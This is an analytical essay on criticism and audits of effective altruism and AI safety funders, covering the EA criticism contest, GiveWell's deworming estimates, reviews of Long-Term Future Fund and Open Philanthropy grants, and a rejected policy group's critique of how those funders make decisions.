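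The judge also had an explanation for readers who found the winners too tame. The judge argued that fundamental criticism rarely changes anyone's mind at once. It makes people slightly more alert to a problem, and after perhaps three years they think differently and have forgotten what they read. This probably happens sometimes, but the theory is convenient for a contest judge, because it is hard to distinguish criticism whose influence has been forgotten from criticism that had none. The judge admitted that the panel's weaknesses were a smaller part of the explanation.

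The judge did report changing their mind about other subjects. Van Nostrand's entry persuaded the judge that the movement had handled its message about veganism badly and had plausibly done some harm. Another entry convinced the judge that aesthetics deserves more respect. According to the retrospective, the best criticism was never entered in the contest because it would have been unseemly for its author to win.

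### The warning about Bankman-Fried

One essay that did not win a prize later seemed prophetic. Someone writing as Sven Rone argued on Medium that EA was not above conflicts of interest, and used Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's largest donors, as the main example. Bankman-Fried had pledged to give away his whole fortune. Rone argued that depending on such rich donors gave the movement a reason to adopt political and moral positions that suited them. 80,000 Hours, an EA career advice organisation, had covered Bankman-Fried very favourably. Rone thought Bankman-Fried's donations made its coverage of him, and of subjects such as cryptocurrency, untrustworthy. Rone asked the movement to declare and reduce such conflicts, including those that come from friendship and prestige.

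After the results came out, one of the judges posted a personal list of entries that had narrowly missed a prize or deserved more attention. The list included Rone's essay, though the judge was "unsure about including this post" and did not accept all of its specific claims. The judge thought it identified a real danger in getting so much money from so few sources, and also wanted to bring it to EA's online forum, where it did not seem to have appeared.

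FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Bankman-Fried had used billions of dollars of its customers' deposits without their knowledge, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later.

Rone was right that the movement relied too much on Bankman-Fried and examined him too little. But Rone worried that his money would distort what people in EA believed and said, and did not suggest that he had stolen it or that it would suddenly disappear. Rone's proposed remedies would have made coverage of Bankman-Fried more balanced, but would not have protected a researcher whose salary depended on a Future Fund grant.

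While FTX was still buying other companies, a reader commenting on the contest results asked why nobody had written about how Bankman-Fried made his fortune, and whether some of it came from fees on scams and money laundering in the cryptocurrency markets. The reader suspected FTX's customers and partners, whereas the fraud was inside the company. But the reader was right to ask where the money came from, since the winning entries that dealt with money covered only how funders spent it.

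The rules may have discouraged such an entry. Vaintrob and colleagues advised people not to criticise an individual's actions or question their motives, especially without asking the person first. They suggested taking complaints unsuitable for publication to CEA's community health team. Advice like this prevents a lot of unfair personal attacks. But when a movement gets much of its money from one person, a reviewer who leaves out his conduct misses one of the largest risks the movement faces.

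Even an ideal contest would probably not have exposed the fraud, because the evidence was in FTX's internal accounts. But critics could have asked, without inside knowledge, what would happen to EA organisations if Bankman-Fried's money vanished. FTX's collapse also made it riskier for researchers to offend Open Philanthropy, because they could no longer turn to the Future Fund, which had been a large alternative funder.

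### The entry that changed GiveWell's estimates

The clearest effect of any entry was on GiveWell, which does not fund AI safety. Joel McGuire, Samuel Dupret and Michael Plant of the Happier Lives Institute, a wellbeing research group, examined GiveWell's estimate of the benefits of treating children for intestinal worms. Most of the estimated benefit comes from higher earnings in adulthood. GiveWell averaged the results of a Kenyan study's three follow-ups, done about 10, 15 and 20 years later, and assumed that the benefit stayed constant, but the results seemed to decline over time.

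Cohen, a GiveWell researcher, accepted that GiveWell had given this too little weight, but disputed the size of the correction. The critics had started the decline from the average of the three results. If the benefit declined, it must have started above that average, perhaps at twice the figure they used. The apparent decline might also be partly chance, because each of the three estimates was imprecise. McGuire's side later agreed that a higher starting point was reasonable and would make the correction much smaller.

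Cohen had a further argument, which the critics had found suspicious. GiveWell already cut the Kenyan result by 87 percent because it was sceptical of so large an effect. If the measured effect fell, GiveWell would make a smaller cut. This can look like adjusting one number to rescue another, but it follows from how the estimate combines prior beliefs with evidence. In Cohen's example, someone expects an effect of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25, and a study finds an effect of 10 with a standard deviation of 1. Weighting each figure by the inverse of its squared standard deviation gives

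(0.5 × 16 + 10 × 1) ÷ 17 ≈ 1.1

If the study instead finds an effect of 5, half as large, the combined estimate falls by only a little over a quarter, to about 0.8.

Cohen's best guess was that the criticism would lower the estimated value of deworming by 10 to 30 percent. If GiveWell had made the change in 2019, it would have recommended $2 million to $8 million less for deworming, out of a total of $55 million. These figures are unusually specific for the effect of a criticism. GiveWell produced them before the EA contest had chosen any winners, and the contest then awarded the entry $1,000.

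Arjmand, who worked on special projects at GiveWell, said the entry had also helped to inspire GiveWell's own contest, Change Our Mind. The critics published their post on 25 July 2022, and GiveWell announced its contest on 6 September, according to the forum's page on the *GiveWell Change Our Mind Contest* (2022). In the rules, GiveWell used the post as an example of a strong entry and asked for criticisms of its existing cost-effectiveness models that would change an estimate by at least 10 percent. Arjmand explained that GiveWell had left out broader criticism because it would be harder to assess.

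In December, GiveWell reported 49 qualifying entries. It awarded them $99,500 and gave another $20,000 to the Happier Lives Institute for the post that had inspired the contest. A researcher extracted 100 suggestions and recorded in a dashboard whether GiveWell planned to act on each one. One winning entry was likely to change the estimate for a water treatment programme by roughly 5 to 10 percent. GiveWell did not expect the entries to add or remove any recommended charity, though they might shift money between programmes.

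Bates won another $5,000 in GiveWell's contest for his reconstruction of its model. One of the two first prizes went to an entry on the model's treatment of uncertainty, the weakness he had stressed. A year later, GiveWell promised to publish ranges alongside its final estimates. When someone later asked about the ranges on EA's forum, a GiveWell researcher acknowledged that they were missing and should be there. GiveWell still did not intend to base its decisions on them, because it preferred to make sceptical adjustments to individual inputs. The delay is unimpressive, but an outsider could notice it because GiveWell had published a specific commitment.

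GiveWell also removed four deworming programmes from its list of top charities that year, but not because of the criticism from McGuire and his colleagues. Devex's *GiveWell drops four deworming programs* attributes the decision to uncertainty about the programmes' impact, and reports that GiveWell still thought them highly cost-effective. It is also unclear how much credit the EA contest deserves for the deworming post, since its authors worked for the Happier Lives Institute, a research group that might have published it without a prize. The institute's *Four prize-winning posts from 2022* also lists four recommendations it made to GiveWell about explaining its assumptions and showing how sensitive its results are to them.

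No AI safety funder seems to have reported changing a grant or a procedure because of an entry. The closest case is a Survival and Flourishing Fund grant to Van Nostrand, who was testing vegans for nutritional deficiencies to follow up her entry about their diets. Two public winning entries were about Open Philanthropy, and Lin's was about an author on its staff, but the contest did not require any organisation to reply. The organisers had offered to pass each criticism to the people who most needed to read it and hoped to arrange meetings between winners and decision-makers. They did not promise to publish what those people decided.

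## Audits by outsiders using public grant records

Few critics have tried to find out what an AI safety funder's grants achieved, although nobody needs the funder's permission to do so. An auditor can take the funder's published list of grants, choose a period or subject, search online for what each grantee has produced since, and sort the grants by outcome. The auditor can also skip the search and just add up the money by year and subject, which takes hours instead of weeks but only shows what the funder paid for.

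Both kinds of audit depend on how much the funder publishes. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) paid out 327 grants worth $12.16 million from January 2022 to April 2023. It disclosed that 52 of the grantees, who had received $1.41 million, asked it not to report on their grants. Such reports had become optional in 2021. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues announced the change in *July 2021*, a payout report that they admitted was substantially delayed. The fund could also refer applicants to private donors who published nothing, and an auditor would then find no trace of the grant.

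Rejected applications are a bigger gap. *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* reports that the fund received 878 applications and made 263 grants between March 2022 and March 2023. Outsiders could look up most of the grants but almost none of the other 600 or so applications. They could therefore find projects that the fund should not have supported, but not good projects that it had turned down. The fund's *The grant decision boundary* is a partial substitute, describing applications that were narrowly accepted or rejected. It can show donors roughly what an extra dollar would buy, but auditors can't investigate the projects because the managers fictionalised the details to protect applicants.

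The Long-Term Future Fund did try to make up for secrecy in one case. Its grant report *November 2020* (2020) describes an anonymous grant of up to $40,000 to a PhD student in AI safety. The managers conceded that anonymity made it harder for donors to hold them to account, so they asked Rohin Shah, a well-known researcher with no role at the fund, to review the grant. He thought it was clearly good enough to fund. This was a sensible check, though the managers chose both the grant and the reviewer.

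### Sempere's review of early LTFF grants

In June 2021, Sempere, a forecasting researcher, published what seems to be the most detailed public audit of an AI safety funder's results. Ozzie Gooen of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute had suggested it, partly to see how much an outsider could find out without much help from the people involved. Sempere chose the fund's November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, which gave every grantee at least two years to produce something. He examined 23 grants and skipped another five, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest. For each grant, he briefly searched Google and two online forums, then assessed whether the project had achieved the fund's stated purpose or, if the plan had changed, something similarly valuable.

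| Outcome | Grants | Money | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 | 22% |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 | 18% |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 | 10% |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 | 14% |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 | 36% |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 | 100% |

Sempere described this as a success rate of 30 to 40 percent. He found it intuitively disappointing, but thought it might mean that the fund was taking the right amount of risk. The rate in his own table is slightly higher. Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48 percent, did at least as well as expected, and they received 41 percent of the money.

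The six grants with very little information make either figure doubtful. The success rate was 48 percent if all six failed and 74 percent if they all succeeded. These grants averaged about $48,000, compared with $30,000 for the rest, so the method worked worst on larger grants. Sempere at first took the lack of information as a bad sign, but when he followed up on some of the grants, he learned that a few grantees had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

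Eight days after his review, Sempere (2021) estimated in *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* that it contained two significant errors and about six minor ones in 24 grants (the table lists 23). He did not say which grants were affected. If each significant error had caused a grant to be misclassified as a success or a failure, the true number of successes could be from nine to 13, or 39 to 57 percent. That error rate is tolerable in a rough survey of a portfolio, but it would be unfair to a grantee wrongly marked as a failure.

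That risk was one of his reasons for keeping the grant-by-grant version private. Many grantees were individuals who had taken a reasonable gamble, and a public verdict could embarrass them or lead others to treat them badly. *Measure is unceasing* (Sempere, 2021) lists five options, from publishing every evaluation to publishing only the totals. Sempere chose the second most cautious, publishing the totals and two examples. The totals showed how many grants had disappointed him, but both examples were favourable, and readers could not check his other 21 judgements. He might have been able to publish a few more, since one 2019 grantee offered in the comments to have his own evaluation made public.

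The method needs a lot of judgement, as the two published examples show. One was a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. His videos averaged about 20,000 views at the time, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000. Assuming one such grant a year, Sempere put the cost at 7 cents a view (his figures give about 8) and rated the grant more successful than expected. He acknowledged that what mattered was whether the videos led to more researchers, donors or wider social change, which he could not measure. The other was a $50,000 grant for a community centre in Moscow. Its website was in Russian, which Sempere did not read, so he relied largely on what the organiser told him.

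Sempere noticed that people who had already done the kind of work they proposed got significantly better results. Researchers with well-defined plans also seemed to do well. But he had never seen the applications, and he warned that he might be calling a plan vague because it had failed. Much of the sample also came from an unusual round. The Long-Term Future Fund (2019) explained that it had reopened applications for two more weeks because an unexpected donation of about $715,000 arrived after they closed.

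More fundamentally, counting successes does not measure how much good a fund did, because one very large success can outweigh many failures. Readers of Sempere's review disagreed about his result for this reason. One thought so many successes meant the fund was too cautious, while another pointed out that a single grant could have produced 99 percent of the benefit without the table showing it. Sempere agreed that leaving out total value was a weakness of the review.

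The funder's response was friendly. Some of the fund's managers read the private version and found it at least somewhat useful. The executive director of EA Funds encouraged more people to criticise its grants, and suggested paying perhaps $2,000 for any review that scored above 120 in the forum's voting, whatever it concluded. Payment would then have depended on the forum's readers rather than on the fund's opinion of the review.

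### The reviewer's own grant

The Long-Term Future Fund was probably providing part of Sempere's income when he reviewed it. The fund lists a $41,337 grant to him for a year of independent research, in a round it paid out on 29 November 2020. The record doesn't include a start date, but if the year began around then, the review came out roughly halfway through it. The grant covered forecasting research with Gooen, who suggested the review, and work on when philanthropists should spend their money. The fund may therefore have indirectly paid for a review of its own earlier grants that it had not requested.

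The review does not mention this grant, although Sempere left out five grantees because of conflicts of interest. The failure to mention it was probably an oversight rather than an attempt at concealment, because the fund had already published the grant under his name. Still, readers would have had to search another document to find it. Oliver Habryka, who had led the fund when it made the grants under review, was still one of its managers when it funded Sempere.

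Nothing in the published results suggests that Sempere went easy on the fund. He called the success rate disappointing, though his table supported a more flattering description, and a year later he entered a harsh critique of Open Philanthropy's criminal justice grants in the EA criticism contest. But the decisions where leniency would matter most, such as whether to label a grant "not successful" or "very little information", are in the private version. His finding deserves somewhat less weight than it would from a reviewer without a grant, because an auditor who works from public records doesn't need the funder's cooperation but may still need its money.

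### The $100,000 video game

Three years later, Nicolae looked through the same fund's grants database and wrote about one entry. In July 2022 the LTFF had approved $100,000 for the company Lone Pine Games to develop and market a video game about the "stop button problem". This is the difficulty of building an AI that will let people switch it off even though that would prevent it from completing its task. Almost two years later, Nicolae could find no mention of the game outside the fund's own website. The company had abandoned its one earlier release, a city simulator. Nicolae added that YouTube videos by Miles already explained the problem clearly, and that the money could have saved the lives of 20 to 30 children.

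The manager who had been the grant's main evaluator agreed that it looked bad in retrospect and said he probably would not make it today. He explained that the fund had approved it when money was abundant, partly because of FTX, and good projects were hard to find. The LTFF's scoring threshold rose afterwards, which fits this explanation. He also said that most early projects of this kind come to nothing, and that $100,000 pays for only a few months of a competent software engineer's time.

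He was blunter about Nicolae's claim that donors expected GiveWell's standards. He begged readers, "do not expect any kind of rigorous analysis comparable to GiveWell's" from anyone funding work on the long-term future, and told those who wanted such rigour not to give to the LTFF. Another manager pointed out that the fund's average grant was about $40,000 and GiveWell's was over $5 million, so the fund could not put nearly as much effort into each decision.

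Some of the criticism was weak. The LTFF had promised donors that it would spend their money on the long-term future, so its managers could not have bought bed nets instead. The comparison with saving children's lives is therefore an argument against giving to the fund at all. A fair test of the managers would compare the game with other projects they could have funded. The existence of Miles's videos also doesn't show that a game would have been useless, since the game might have reached different people.

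One failed grant is very weak evidence about the quality of a fund that expects most of its grants to fail. Suppose a donor thinks a fund is equally likely to have a 10 percent success rate or a 5 percent success rate. If a randomly chosen grant failed, the probability that the fund has the lower rate rises only from 50 percent to 95 / (95 + 90), or about 51 percent. Nicolae also picked his example after looking through many grants, not at random, and any fund with hundreds of grants will have at least one failure that looks embarrassing.

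A commenter argued that releasing a game that changed nobody's mind would be an ordinary failure for a fund that takes risks, but that never releasing the game was different because a grantee should be likely to deliver the promised product. The fund had paid the whole sum without tying it to progress. A manager said he would probably set concrete conditions if he made a similar grant now, though doing so could double the time needed to assess an application. He believed the company had put in the hours it promised, and he was reluctant to ask for money back unless a grantee had misused it.

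Nicolae claimed to have found many other cases, some worse, including people paid to make online content who had produced hardly any. That claim matters far more than the video game, but Nicolae did not publish a list of the cases with the post.

A list of bad cases would still have been weaker evidence than a random sample. Outsiders can often tell whether a promised book, course or software exists, though they usually can't tell whether the grant reduced the risk from AI. Suppose that half of a weak fund's grantees deliver what they promised, and 80 percent of a well-run fund's do. An auditor who samples 20 grants at random, and calls the fund well run if at least 14 delivered, will classify the weak fund correctly about 94 percent of the time and the well-run fund about 91 percent of the time. The audit would take a volunteer a few weeks at most. The auditor would need to write to grantees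 with no visible output before counting them as failures, because some such grantees that Sempere looked at turned out to have done the work.

Even if the Lone Pine grant had produced a finished game, people might still have disagreed about the grant's value, as two people at LTFF did about *Universal Paperclips*. In that game, which attracted more than 450,000 players in its first 11 days, the player is an AI that turns everything into paperclips. One LTFF manager knew of nobody who had started working on AI safety because of it and took this as a reason to doubt such projects. The main evaluator of the Lone Pine grant knew several people who had discovered ideas about AI safety through the game, and thought it had probably been worth more than $100,000.

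### Checking grants against the funder's own words

Nicolae's complaint was partly about labelling. The LTFF said it aimed to "positively influence the long-term trajectory of civilization", which is so broad that almost any grant would fit. Its website also classed the fund as high-risk and warned that many of its grants might have little or no effect. One commenter objected that the warning appeared in faint text and that the site otherwise presented the fund as equivalent to the safer ones. The site described the risk accurately, but a donor could easily overlook the warning.

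The public grant record was less helpful about subject matter. In the November 2020 round, six of the 11 grants were clearly about AI, and they would account for about 72 percent of the money if every grantee received the maximum. The others included $3,579 to study how long institutions last and $9,798 for a student's research on lifting COVID-19 restrictions. An auditor going by titles would probably count the COVID-19 grant as a departure from the fund's purpose. But the manager who recommended it had written that the research was unlikely to affect the long-term future much, and that the grant was meant to advance the career of a promising AI safety researcher. Outsiders could not challenge that reasoning if the fund had not published it.

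Published reasoning is most useful when it contains a worry or prediction that someone can check later. When Open Philanthropy paid to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group in Washington, it wrote that CSET might do harm by attracting premature regulation of AI. In 2021 Sempere read testimony to Congress and federal commissions by people connected with CSET. He found it mostly careful and nuanced, which was some evidence that the harm had not occurred. He could not tell whether the testimony had changed any policy, and he wondered how far to defer to Open Philanthropy, which probably knew more than it had published.

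Sempere assessed the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a research group in Cambridge, by skimming its researchers' past work. He judged that about five were doing work aligned with his priorities, about four were uncertain and about 14 were "unaligned or unproductive". Commenters called this almost unfairly subjective, and he reported their objection alongside his assessment.

Sempere mostly left out organisations that a writer called Larks already covered in a yearly *AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison*. Larks compared research charities rather than judging how well funders chose among them. A donor could use such a comparison to check whether a funder's grantees had been productive. This would not help much with the LTFF, though, because it gave a large share of its grants to individuals and small projects, which such a comparison is unlikely to include.

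### Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants in 2024

In 2024 an analyst spent a few hours with Open Philanthropy's grants database and produced the best-known outside tally of its AI grants. The analyst selected the entries under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", removed those about policy, and sorted the rest by research topic. Grants for technical AI safety came to $28 million so far that year, and 68 percent of that was for evaluations and benchmarks, which are tests of what AI systems can do. Excluding evaluations and benchmarks, spending was $62.1 million in 2022, $43.4 million in 2023 and a projected $10.8 million in 2024, which would be a fall of 83 percent in two years.

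The projection seems to assume that Open Philanthropy would keep spending at the same rate until December. Grants for work other than evaluations made up 32 percent of $28 million, or about $9 million. If that was the total for the first ten months, the same rate would give $10.8 million for the full year. A constant rate is a fragile assumption for a funder that makes large, irregular grants. But the projection would have to be badly wrong to overturn the finding, because Open Philanthropy would have needed to approve about $34 million in non-evaluation grants in the last two months to match 2023.

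Leaving out evaluations made much more difference. On the same ten-month assumption, technical grants of every kind would have reached about $34 million in 2024. The analyst gave no figure for evaluations in 2022, but the total fell by about 46 percent if there were none and by more if there were any. So the funder seems to have cut its technical grants in this category by roughly half or more. The steeper 83 percent fall also reflects a shift towards evaluations, largely due to one call for proposals on benchmarks.

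The analyst treated evaluations separately because good tests may show that a dangerous system has arrived, but they do not make it safe, and its developer might go ahead anyway. This is a reasonable objection to Open Philanthropy's priorities, but a reader who thinks evaluations are among the most useful kinds of safety research would see a smaller decline in the same grants. The sorting was also rough, since the analyst mostly went by the grants' names and expected some errors.

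Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, later reported committing $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024, about five times the full-year total that the analyst's figures imply. Part of the gap must come from different definitions. The funder may have recorded much of its fieldbuilding, which means training people and supporting the organisations they work in, under another heading in the database. Some grants may also have appeared there late or not at all.

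This leaves about $134 million that the analyst's method missed. If a quarter of it had gone to technical research other than evaluations, spending on such research in 2024 would have matched the analyst's figure for 2023. But the same method could have missed money in 2022 and 2023 too, so the comparison may be unfair. Given the $168 million, the analyst's figures are a poor guide to how much Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety, but that amount alone is not enough to tell whether technical research declined.

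Better evidence on that comes from inside the funder. Gooen had complained in a separate critique that Open Philanthropy had given surprisingly little support to technical AI safety for several years, with perhaps one full-time grantmaker. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants there, replied that its work in the area had been "too bottlenecked by our grantmaking capacity" over the past year or two, partly because it had struggled to hire people with the right technical skills. He was setting up a new team and expected to publish an open call for applications within a few months.

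Favaloro's reply supports the analyst's general impression, since an employee would have little reason to concede a shortfall that did not exist. It also points to a cause that nobody could have found in the database, a lack of staff to investigate grants. The analyst's totals could also have meant that Open Philanthropy had lost interest in most technical research. In partial defence, Favaloro added that when the funder looked for opportunities it was missing, it had been surprised by how few excellent projects were ready for money. That claim is harder to assess from outside, because a funder with one or two technical grantmakers might overlook good projects, and researchers who see little money on offer might never propose them.

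### Why nobody has audited the newest grants

No outsider seems to have published an audit of what AI safety grants from 2025 or 2026 achieved. Manifund's bulletin adds up the money for those years but does not assess results. It may be too early to assess them, since Sempere waited two years before judging grants much smaller than most of today's. An audit of spending by topic could be done already, and would be more useful now that Coefficient Giving's AI safety budget is several times larger than in 2024.

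Older grants have not attracted much scrutiny either. In a 2024 discussion of Nicolae's post, a commenter who had examined EA Funds for the 2022 criticism contest said that EA Funds had made hundreds of grants without publishing any assessment of the results. Another commenter pointed to Sempere's review. The first was surprised to learn of it but still thought his complaint held, because the review covered only about two dozen grants from one fund.

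Gooen thought that 2 to 8 percent of the LTFF's budget would be reasonable to spend on evaluating grants, but observed that funders often show little interest in paying for it. Participants in *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?* (2023) gave other reasons for the lack of an evaluator. One noted that work on the long-term future gives no concrete feedback, which makes comparisons messy. Another, who called his own answer somewhat cynical, argued that people usually start charity evaluators to challenge how a field spends its money, and that people in the EA movement feel little need to challenge a field that EA organisations already dominate.

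If the second explanation is right, more people outside EA should audit funders as the sums grow. They would be less likely than Sempere to hold a grant from the funder they were examining, but they would also have less complete records. Sempere could read the LTFF's published reasons for every grant in his sample. An auditor who relied on Coefficient Giving's database today would miss even its $160 million grant to Resolution.

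## Criticism from applicants, grantees and insiders

Public records show a funder's grants but not its refusals, though rejected applicants know about their own. In 2025 Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), published the refusals CAIP had received as part of what is probably the longest public critique of how AI safety funders choose grants.

CAIP lobbied the US Congress for laws to guard against catastrophic risks from AI. In two years it held 406 meetings with congressional staff, and three offices accepted its edits to draft bills. SFF had funded it more than once, but by spring 2025 none of the five largest institutional funders would pay for it to continue. When Green-Lowe appealed to the public for donations, CAIP had 30 days of money left, and it later closed. The appeal became the first of seven posts, collected as *An Activist View of AI Governance*. In them,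 Green-Lowe argued that funders spend too much on research and too little on advocacy, meaning direct efforts to persuade politicians, and he blamed this on whom the funders hire and how they make decisions.

### Counting researchers and advocates

Green-Lowe used websites and LinkedIn profiles to count the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates in US AI governance, a ratio of 3.6 to one. He has not published the list, though he offered to show it to people with a specific objection. He left out CAIP's ten staff because he expected them to lose their jobs. The imbalance remains large when the method is adjusted. Counting all ten as advocates would lower the ratio to 3.1, and Green-Lowe's own allowance for researchers who do some lobbying lowered it to just under three.

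The count doesn't show what the ratio of researchers to advocates should be. Green-Lowe argues that researchers do good mainly by making advocates more effective, so they add little when there are few advocates to help. His argument assumes that the field already has ideas worth advocating, and he listed eleven policy proposals that nobody had developed into detailed legislation. Someone who is unsure whether regulation would reduce the risk at all, as Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy was in 2020, might still want the research first.

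Tax law also favours research. In the United States, donations to nonprofits that mainly lobby are not tax-deductible, and many foundations cannot fund them. Tristan Williams, a former CAIP employee whose account of its closure influenced *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors*, guessed that direct advocacy receives about 2.5 percent of AI safety funding, with a plausible range of 1 to 15 percent. Because of the tax rules, some of that shortfall would exist even if all grantmakers had lobbying experience. Open Philanthropy had also made a large grant to another advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, so it was not opposed to advocacy in general.

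*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* has since presented the ratio as one for "US AI safety", but Green-Lowe had excluded everyone doing technical safety research.

His second count covered the grantmakers at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the LTFF and SFF. He found 15 people with a mainly academic background and one definite expert in political advocacy. Another five cases were borderline, including some jobs Longview had not yet filled, and ten people had minor political experience. He counted each borderline case as half an advocate and half a researcher, and each of the ten with minor experience as 15 percent of an advocate. He also counted three of those ten as half a researcher each. His result of almost four researchers per advocate depends heavily on the borderline cases.

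| How the five borderline cases count | Researchers | Advocates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All as advocates | 16.5 | 7.5 | 2.2 to 1 |
| Half and half, as Green-Lowe counted them | 19 | 5 | 3.8 to 1 |
| All as researchers | 21.5 | 2.5 | 8.6 to 1 |

Researchers outnumber advocates in every row, but that doesn't show that staff backgrounds caused the funding pattern, because an organisation that had already decided to fund research would naturally hire people who understand it. Green-Lowe's better evidence is Open Philanthropy's 2016 admission that its approach risked leaving decisions to "an intellectually insulated set of people who reinforce each others' views". Funders do consult outside political experts, but Green-Lowe thought that many of these experts were too junior and that nothing obliged a grantmaker to record overruling them.

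He also found nobody on the five AI safety teams who had worked as a grantmaker at a traditional foundation. The closest was someone who had spent ten years raising money for charities, which is a different skill. Funders may not consider this a weakness. Muehlhauser has said that general grantmaking jobs often suit people straight out of university, citing four of his own hires who had "moved tons of money" and contributed to strategy within 18 months. That shows they could do the work quickly, but not whether they chose the right grants.

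### What the funders told CAIP

| Funder | Its explanation |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | CAIP would not add enough to clear an "especially high bar" for lobbying groups, and its political skill and lobbying record were in doubt |
| Longview | CAIP was doing good work, but donors had more promising options in AI policy |
| LTFF | A standard rejection in March 2024, with no feedback because of the number of applications |
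| SFF | Anonymous comments from recommenders, and one round of follow-up questions |
| Macroscopic | It had discussed CAIP with advisers and decided against a grant |

None of these replies contained a score or a benchmark. One SFF recommender admitted, "I was mainly deferring to what DC people told me". Green-Lowe cited two other applicants who could not find out how Open Philanthropy had judged them: Apart Research, an AI safety group, and a senior director at the Brookings Institution with over 15 years of advocacy experience.

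Two of the funders had some formal method. Open Philanthropy had published six considerations for AI governance grants: the applicant's theory of how the work would help, track record, strategic judgement, awareness of risks, cost-effectiveness, and whether the project was the right size for the programme. But it weighed them "holistically", and its letter seems to touch on only two or three. Each LTFF score was a single overall number from −5 to +5 that didn't show the strengths or weaknesses behind it.

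The letters are the most valuable part of the series, because only an applicant could have published them and their contents don't depend on his opinion of the funders. But they show only what the funders told him, which may be less than the funders knew. GWWC's evaluation of Longview gives mixed evidence about the quality of funders' analysis, since Longview's files on the grants it made usually weighed the case against them but used no common measure of benefit. The letters therefore show that applicants learned little, but they are weaker evidence that the funders' analysis was poor.

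### The argument for scoring rubrics

A scoring rubric is a written list of criteria, with the points each is worth and what earns them. Green-Lowe had used rubrics for five years at HomeBase, which ran competitions for homelessness funding in about 30 counties. A housing programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised, three for enrolling clients in health insurance and two for helping them raise their incomes. Independent judges scored the criteria that needed judgement, and everyone could see the results. He argues from six premises that AI safety funders should do something similar.

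1. Grantmakers, like everyone else, drift towards conclusions that feel comfortable, and former researchers are comfortable with research.
2. Experience does not correct this in AI governance, because nobody can observe which grants made a catastrophe less likely.
3. A grantmaker who has to award points against written definitions can favour a weak project only by misreporting it, which most would be unwilling to do.
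4. Published criteria let outsiders challenge a funder's priorities and let applicants plan. CAIP might have changed its work, or never spent about $2 million.
5. Grantmakers could still overrule the score if they explained why in writing.
6. The cost would be around half a percent of the money granted, or $600,000 a year for a funder giving somewhat over $100 million.

The second premise is a problem for the third. In housing, an apartment is part of what the funder wants to achieve, but a meeting with a congressional aide is only a means, as are the other measures Green-Lowe suggested, such as press coverage, endorsements quoted by politicians and edits to bills. If nobody can tell which grants reduced the risk, funders can't know how many points an edited bill deserves compared with a research paper. A rubric could therefore have the wrong weights, but it would still be an improvement,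 since it would make a funder's decisions more consistent and let critics see and dispute the weights behind them.

Coefficient Giving would dispute the second premise. Its staff say in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that they have learned from hundreds of AI grants over more than a decade, partly through private information about grantees. The post is a recruitment appeal, and outsiders cannot check the claim. But if it is true, a rubric is more practical, because the funder has some basis for choosing the weights.

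The grantmakers Green-Lowe spoke to gave him several reasons for not using rubrics. One feared that grantees would game the measures, for instance by arranging hundreds of pointless meetings. Green-Lowe replied that the funder could also score the quality of the meetings, and that restaurants rarely pass hygiene inspections without cleaning their kitchens. His reply works for kitchen hygiene, but scoring the quality of a meeting requires the kind of personal judgement that the rubric was supposed to limit.

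Another objection concerned cost-effectiveness. An LTFF manager had suggested measuring projects in "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in the probability of catastrophe, so that a project lowering the risk by 0.01 percentage points would avert 100. He later decided that accurate estimates were too difficult and that grantmakers mostly had to rely on their best guesses. Green-Lowe answered that even a rough order of magnitude would help, and that funders who could not manage one should not be choosing between individual grants. That goes too far, because a grantmaker can tell which of two lobbying groups is better run without knowing how much either reduces the risk. But choosing between lobbying and research, the choice Green-Lowe was complaining about, does require some way to compare them. He had himself sent one potential donor a 15-page estimate of the micro-dooms CAIP had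 averted.

A different LTFF manager said the fund had no universal criteria because it deliberately included people with different principles. He also doubted that any functional fund had formal criteria, which Green-Lowe could easily refute by linking to other foundations' rubrics. The point about different principles is a better objection, because managers who all applied the same rubric would also share its mistakes. Green-Lowe proposed that each manager publish a separate set of criteria. The manager said that his own principles were spread across many forum comments and would be a pain to assemble, but without a published list, applicants would have to assemble them themselves.

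Staffing is the most practical obstacle. Hazell (2026) estimates in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that only 30 to 60 people in the world do this work. Much of it is finding founders and designing projects before there is any application to score. According to a comment on Green-Lowe's last post, few qualified people want to do it full time, and part-timers take as long to vet as full-time staff but tend to leave sooner.

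In the study of US medical research proposals, reviewers disagreed about the proposals' merits and also differed in how they turned the same strengths and weaknesses into a score. This suggests that a rubric with fixed points would reduce the differences in scoring but not the disagreement about merits.

Green-Lowe sent the five funders drafts of his last two posts a week before publishing them. Several people corrected facts, but he thought nobody answered his main criticisms. One grantmaker warned that complaining in public could make it harder to recruit the political experts he wanted funders to hire.

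### How far to trust a rejected applicant

Green-Lowe needed the funders' money and began the series by asking readers to replace that funding. Rejected applicants often blame the process even when it was sound, so his opinion that CAIP deserved a grant is weak evidence that it did.

Green-Lowe's explanation for the refusals also changed. One reader guessed that funders had lost confidence when CAIP's co-founder left after less than a year. Green-Lowe agreed, but said the co-founder had lost interest "mostly for private reasons" and that funders had made too much of it. Green-Lowe had earlier written, however, that the co-founder found political change harder than expected and thought CAIP was too weak to succeed in the time available. A funder could reasonably treat that as informed criticism of the organisation.

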